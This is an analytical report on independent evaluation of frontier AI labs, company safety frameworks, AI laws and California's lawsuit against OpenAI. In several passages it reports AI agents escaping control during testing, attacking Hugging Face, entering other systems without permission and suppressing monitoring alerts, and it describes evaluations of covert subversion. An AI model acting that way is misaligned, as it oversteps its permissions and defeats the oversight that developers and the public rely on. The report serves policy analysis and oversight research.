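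OpenAI's 16 November agreements are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares these agreements with two of Anthropic's.

| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Length | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Unclear | Staff encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
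| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | One review | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would reveal it | Four months | Staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
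| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

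METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the broadest in the table because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. It still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Privacy and the law justify the first two exclusions. But METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on facts about architecture to show that models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning in secret, and a new architecture might make that possible. Anthropic could give METR a written statement on this without revealing the whole design, but METR would then have to take the company's word on a point central to its conclusions.

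Apollo's work more closely resembles testing a safety case. Its team of six will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests can't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The last claim supports the third, because a lack of recorded attempts would prove very little if a model's reasoning wouldn't reveal them.

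OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those OpenAI agreed to in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its AI monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what had been redacted.

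### Approved colleagues and no Slack

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers say OpenAI's November agreements fall far short of it. OpenAI chooses which employees some of the assessors can speak to, and in many cases it approves each member of their teams. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The assessors also don't have access to the company's Slack. Speaking to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" under such restrictions.

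The restriction on conversations is the more serious problem. An assessor can ask for a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, and employees are often the people who can tell them. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result is unlikely to say so if OpenAI will hear about the conversation. Private interviews, which METR has requested, would solve this.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule makes some sense, because employees can be wrong and Apollo shouldn't publish rumours as findings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was important.

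OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. The company says it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes a list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring records. That is more than Charnock and colleagues found outside evaluators receiving at the start of the year.

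Both sides are partly right, because access can be deep but narrow. METR will be free to set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Zvi calls the four organisations good choices and is glad the work is happening, but he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. This is a bigger omission than the lack of Slack access. In the summer, OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs and failed to act on them, and an assessment of only the model's behaviour wouldn't reveal such a failure.

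Three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after hearing outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. According to Zvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Zvi doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they may make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors.

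Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide so much of what is investigated or set different terms for each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, since Goodfire needs activations and Transluce needs test results. But these different needs don't explain why Apollo can report on unreleased models while Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

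### Who pays, and how many people it takes

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

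The worry expressed in the letter is justified. Accenture could lose far more from a damaged partnership than it earns from one evaluation, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to be. Anthropic says that the rules on funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and that it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

METR, a nonprofit, avoids part of this problem by relying on donations. It says it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies give it free computing credits and access to their models. A company that disliked METR's findings would have no fee to cut, but it could deny METR further access to its models.

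Goodfire may be the evaluator least independent of the company it is examining. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Such work can still make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI.

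Even a fully independent team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. Krell thinks this comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to give more evaluators access as its models become more capable.

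METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating shows how much work even one question can take. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. A team of six could complete perhaps ten or twelve such studies a year if it did nothing else, which is enough to examine several of a company's most important safety claims but not everything the company does.

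Others in the security industry were more positive. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called Anthropic's decision "the best news I've seen all week". This doesn't conflict with Krell's criticism, since Krell also prefers six evaluators to none. The danger is that the public will treat a review of a few areas as approval of the whole company.

### Evidence that only the evaluator can see

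Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its acceleration study, but not most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

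Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He also said the study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it.

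In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more. Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but an AI evaluator has to rely largely on judgement. Cotra argues that the field can't develop proper standards if that judgement stays hidden.

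McCandlish's argument is strongest for details of training methods, which competitors could copy and few readers need, but much weaker for evidence about how a model misbehaved or how often a monitor missed something, because publishing it mostly helps other companies avoid the same failure. When evidence is too dangerous to publish, a company could show it to a second evaluator and let both evaluators publish their conclusions. If they disagreed, the public would at least learn how much the conclusions depend on judgement.

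### What government institutes add

Government institutes were testing frontier models before embedded evaluators existed. In November 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart, the predecessor of CAISI, published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored below human experts on questions about biological research, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. It also completed 90% of cybersecurity tasks at a non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

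An institute doesn't need a company's fees or partnerships, so it doesn't have the commercial conflict of interest that critics see in Accenture. It can also draw on expertise that a small nonprofit may lack. OpenAI says it values the two institutes for their expertise in national security and measurement as well as machine learning. That expertise is particularly useful for judging whether a model would help a weapons programme or a hostile state's hackers.

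Developers have sometimes given the institutes more information than other outsiders receive. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic shared several versions of their safety classifiers, along with design details and known weaknesses. Such access helps testers find flaws faster, but it could help attackers do the same, so companies have good reason to restrict it to organisations with strong security.

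But the institutes have concentrated on testing models and safeguards rather than observing from inside a company how its staff make decisions. Like METR and Apollo, they also depend on companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted them under voluntary agreements, and UK AISI was one of the two evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

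## How binding the duty to test is

No federal law in the United States requires companies to test frontier models, and their agreements with the government institutes are voluntary. But a developer that stopped testing the largest models altogether would break European law, and would also break California's if its published framework said that it tests them. Even where testing is compulsory, developers choose most of the tests and decide what counts as passing.

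### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can change its own safety framework. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, various senior managers can propose a change, and the legal department oversees the process. Important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". No outsider has to agree. The company publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may find out a month after a rule has changed.

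Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to stop when its safeguards are inadequate.

The argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, the only effect may be that a less careful rival overtakes it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which its careful practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. Amodei says this works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

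Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) defended revisable commitments on other grounds in *Developing AI Risk Management*. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argued that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so critics should worry less about a framework's lack of rigour than about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. This is a good defence of changing a promise after learning something new about risk, but a weaker one of an exception for close races, which has to do with competition.

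A pledge to pause is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a "significant" lead, the old pledge has been dropped for almost every situation where it would have mattered. Anthropic has since delayed a training run anyway, and has voluntarily paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

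OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a different exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

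The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that refusing to help with a cyberattack protects few people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But one careless company could then lower the standard for everyone. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50% of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Whether it did so would depend largely on how strictly it judged the effect on overall risk.

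The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such exception. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. However, OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI also decides what risk is acceptable, so a rival's release could influence that decision even without a formal exception.

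### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of controls. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside evaluator, and to appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release.

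The Accord covers training as well as testing before release. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Companies could therefore comply whether they hired a demanding evaluator or a lenient one. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

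InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that it takes only one company going back on its voluntary commitments to endanger the public. Anthropic's own policy change in February shows how easily a company can go back on them.

### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a plain duty to test. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs). The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce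 these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no pass mark. Developers can sign a more detailed Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk to be within that limit. The Commission can challenge their judgement, but has no official score to hold them to.

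European law has already expanded the risks OpenAI assesses, but it hasn't ensured good tests for them. The company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must consider, so the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes it. It also includes loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as a separate category, and sets levels for a model's ability to deceive and to evade monitoring. Both parts are still underdeveloped. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory, has no levels for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

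California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state reports of serious incidents and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Act doesn't specify which tests the framework should include or what results would be good enough.

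New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York also leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, but would also need a standard to judge whether those tests were good enough.

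Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks also give the companies' lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies to account, although companies first wrote them as voluntary statements. A company that promises a particular test every month can now break the law by missing one. It would face much less legal risk if its framework said only that it "may" run tests when appropriate.

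A framework can also meet the legal requirements and be inadequate. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code, with some material from California's Act and existing company policies. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. This is strong evidence that the legal minimum is low, because METR studied the requirements closely enough to draft a template around them.

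The penalties also differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the Transparency Act. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

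IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

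Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards.

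The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though the court might count violations differently. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more.

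If California wins, developers would have a clearer duty to test *safely*, which is different from a duty to test. A developer could reduce its legal risk by containing its tests better, but also by running fewer of them or recording less of what goes wrong. Much of the complaint relies on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, so another company might disclose less. The Transparency Act limits this danger by making developers report the most serious incidents, but it doesn't cover everything OpenAI has chosen to publish.

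The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September. Laws against deception give a company a reason to describe its tests accurately, but they are less useful against a company that tests very little and makes no claims about its testing.

### Two proposals for crossing capability limits

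On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a rule linking progress in capabilities to progress in safety. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out the mandatory tests. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

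The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can work on its successors, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would therefore give people time to examine each model, but might not slow overall progress much.

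A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if its developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. OpenAI also proposes requiring safeguards at each capability level, starting with monitorability because the company has found more capable models harder to monitor.

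OpenAI's proposal is strongest on what to measure, and Amodei's on who should be able to stop a company. As InfoCom notes, OpenAI's text does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI also accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement. If that judgement stays with the companies, the standards could be as easy to reinterpret as today's frameworks.

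Anthropic's critics doubt that it will push for what Amodei describes. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October the company gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but he says this draft, which would also override some state laws, is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and included none of what the essay recommends.

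Anthropic's record is more mixed than that, since it also backed the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June the company called for a government agency able to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The October draft retreated from that position, and the November essay largely returns to it. Bullock suggests a fair test, in which someone writes the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

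Congress may soon consider AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have called for a bill. Trump could still oppose it, as he has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would address that concern by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies keep enough of a lead to be careful.

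### Whether the law should require tests

Mandatory testing would reduce the advantage a company gains by skipping tests. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and a thorough test costs 5. If only one of them tests, the other releases its model first and takes 70 of the 100. Each untested model also costs both companies 5 on average, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The table shows what one company is left with in each case.

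| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 45 | 20 |
| Company skips the test | 65 | 40 |

Each company gets more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 40, although each would get 45 if both tested. A law changes this if the expected penalty for skipping is more than 20. If regulators catch only half of the companies that skip, the fine has to be more than 40.

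These numbers are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a similar problem when they explain why they don't want to slow down alone. The size of penalties also matters, because releasing a frontier model a few weeks early could easily be worth more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation.

Once testing is compulsory, however, companies have the same incentive to choose an easy test. If the law accepts a superficial test as readily as a thorough one that costs five times as much, a company saves money by choosing the superficial one. Common Dreams reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose, so approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

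A pass can mislead, but a failed test is still useful. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that because evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, safeguards must at least match the abilities that tests have demonstrated, and should exceed them by some unknown margin. A law can therefore reasonably require stronger safeguards, or a halt, when testers find a dangerous ability, but it should not treat a clean result as proof that no safeguards are needed.

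Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by leaving companies liable for harm even if they have met every requirement. A company that passed a weak test would still have a reason to look for dangers the test had missed. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid case-by-case approval by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A pause needs little testing, since a government can stop large training runs without knowing exactly what they would produce. But a permanent ban would require a way to tell which models are "superintelligent", which raises many of the same measurement problems as case-by-case approval.

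Compulsory testing may also favour large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that established companies would shut out newcomers by writing rules that only companies with many lawyers could follow. He also objects that Amodei does not say how to keep regulators honest. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports his criticism.

The burden on small companies depends on which developers the law covers. Anthropic's June proposal covers those that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most startups would be exempt. A company approaching these limits would have to prepare for the costs, but by then it could probably afford them. The greater danger may be that the exemption is too generous. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous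 model to fall, so a small company could eventually build one without having to test it. It therefore proposes reviewing the limits at least once a year and eventually basing them on capabilities.

The hardest problem is that testing methods are still immature. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that premature regulation could be badly designed and hold up progress on managing risk. OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise, which became too easy to be useful in about a year, shows how this might happen. If a law passed in 2025 had required this exercise, companies would have had to keep running it even though they would learn almost nothing from it.

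A law can avoid this by requiring tests and leaving the methods to an agency that updates them, in line with Karnofsky's advice to encourage continuous revision. The agency would need enough expertise to notice when a test is out of date, and enough independence to resist companies that prefer the old one. The law could also require developers to justify their tests' assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart want. They think developers may be able to show that they have considered every important threat from human misuse, although well-resourced attackers would make this difficult. Showing the same for a capable model acting on its own is harder, because the model might find a route that no evaluator had thought of.
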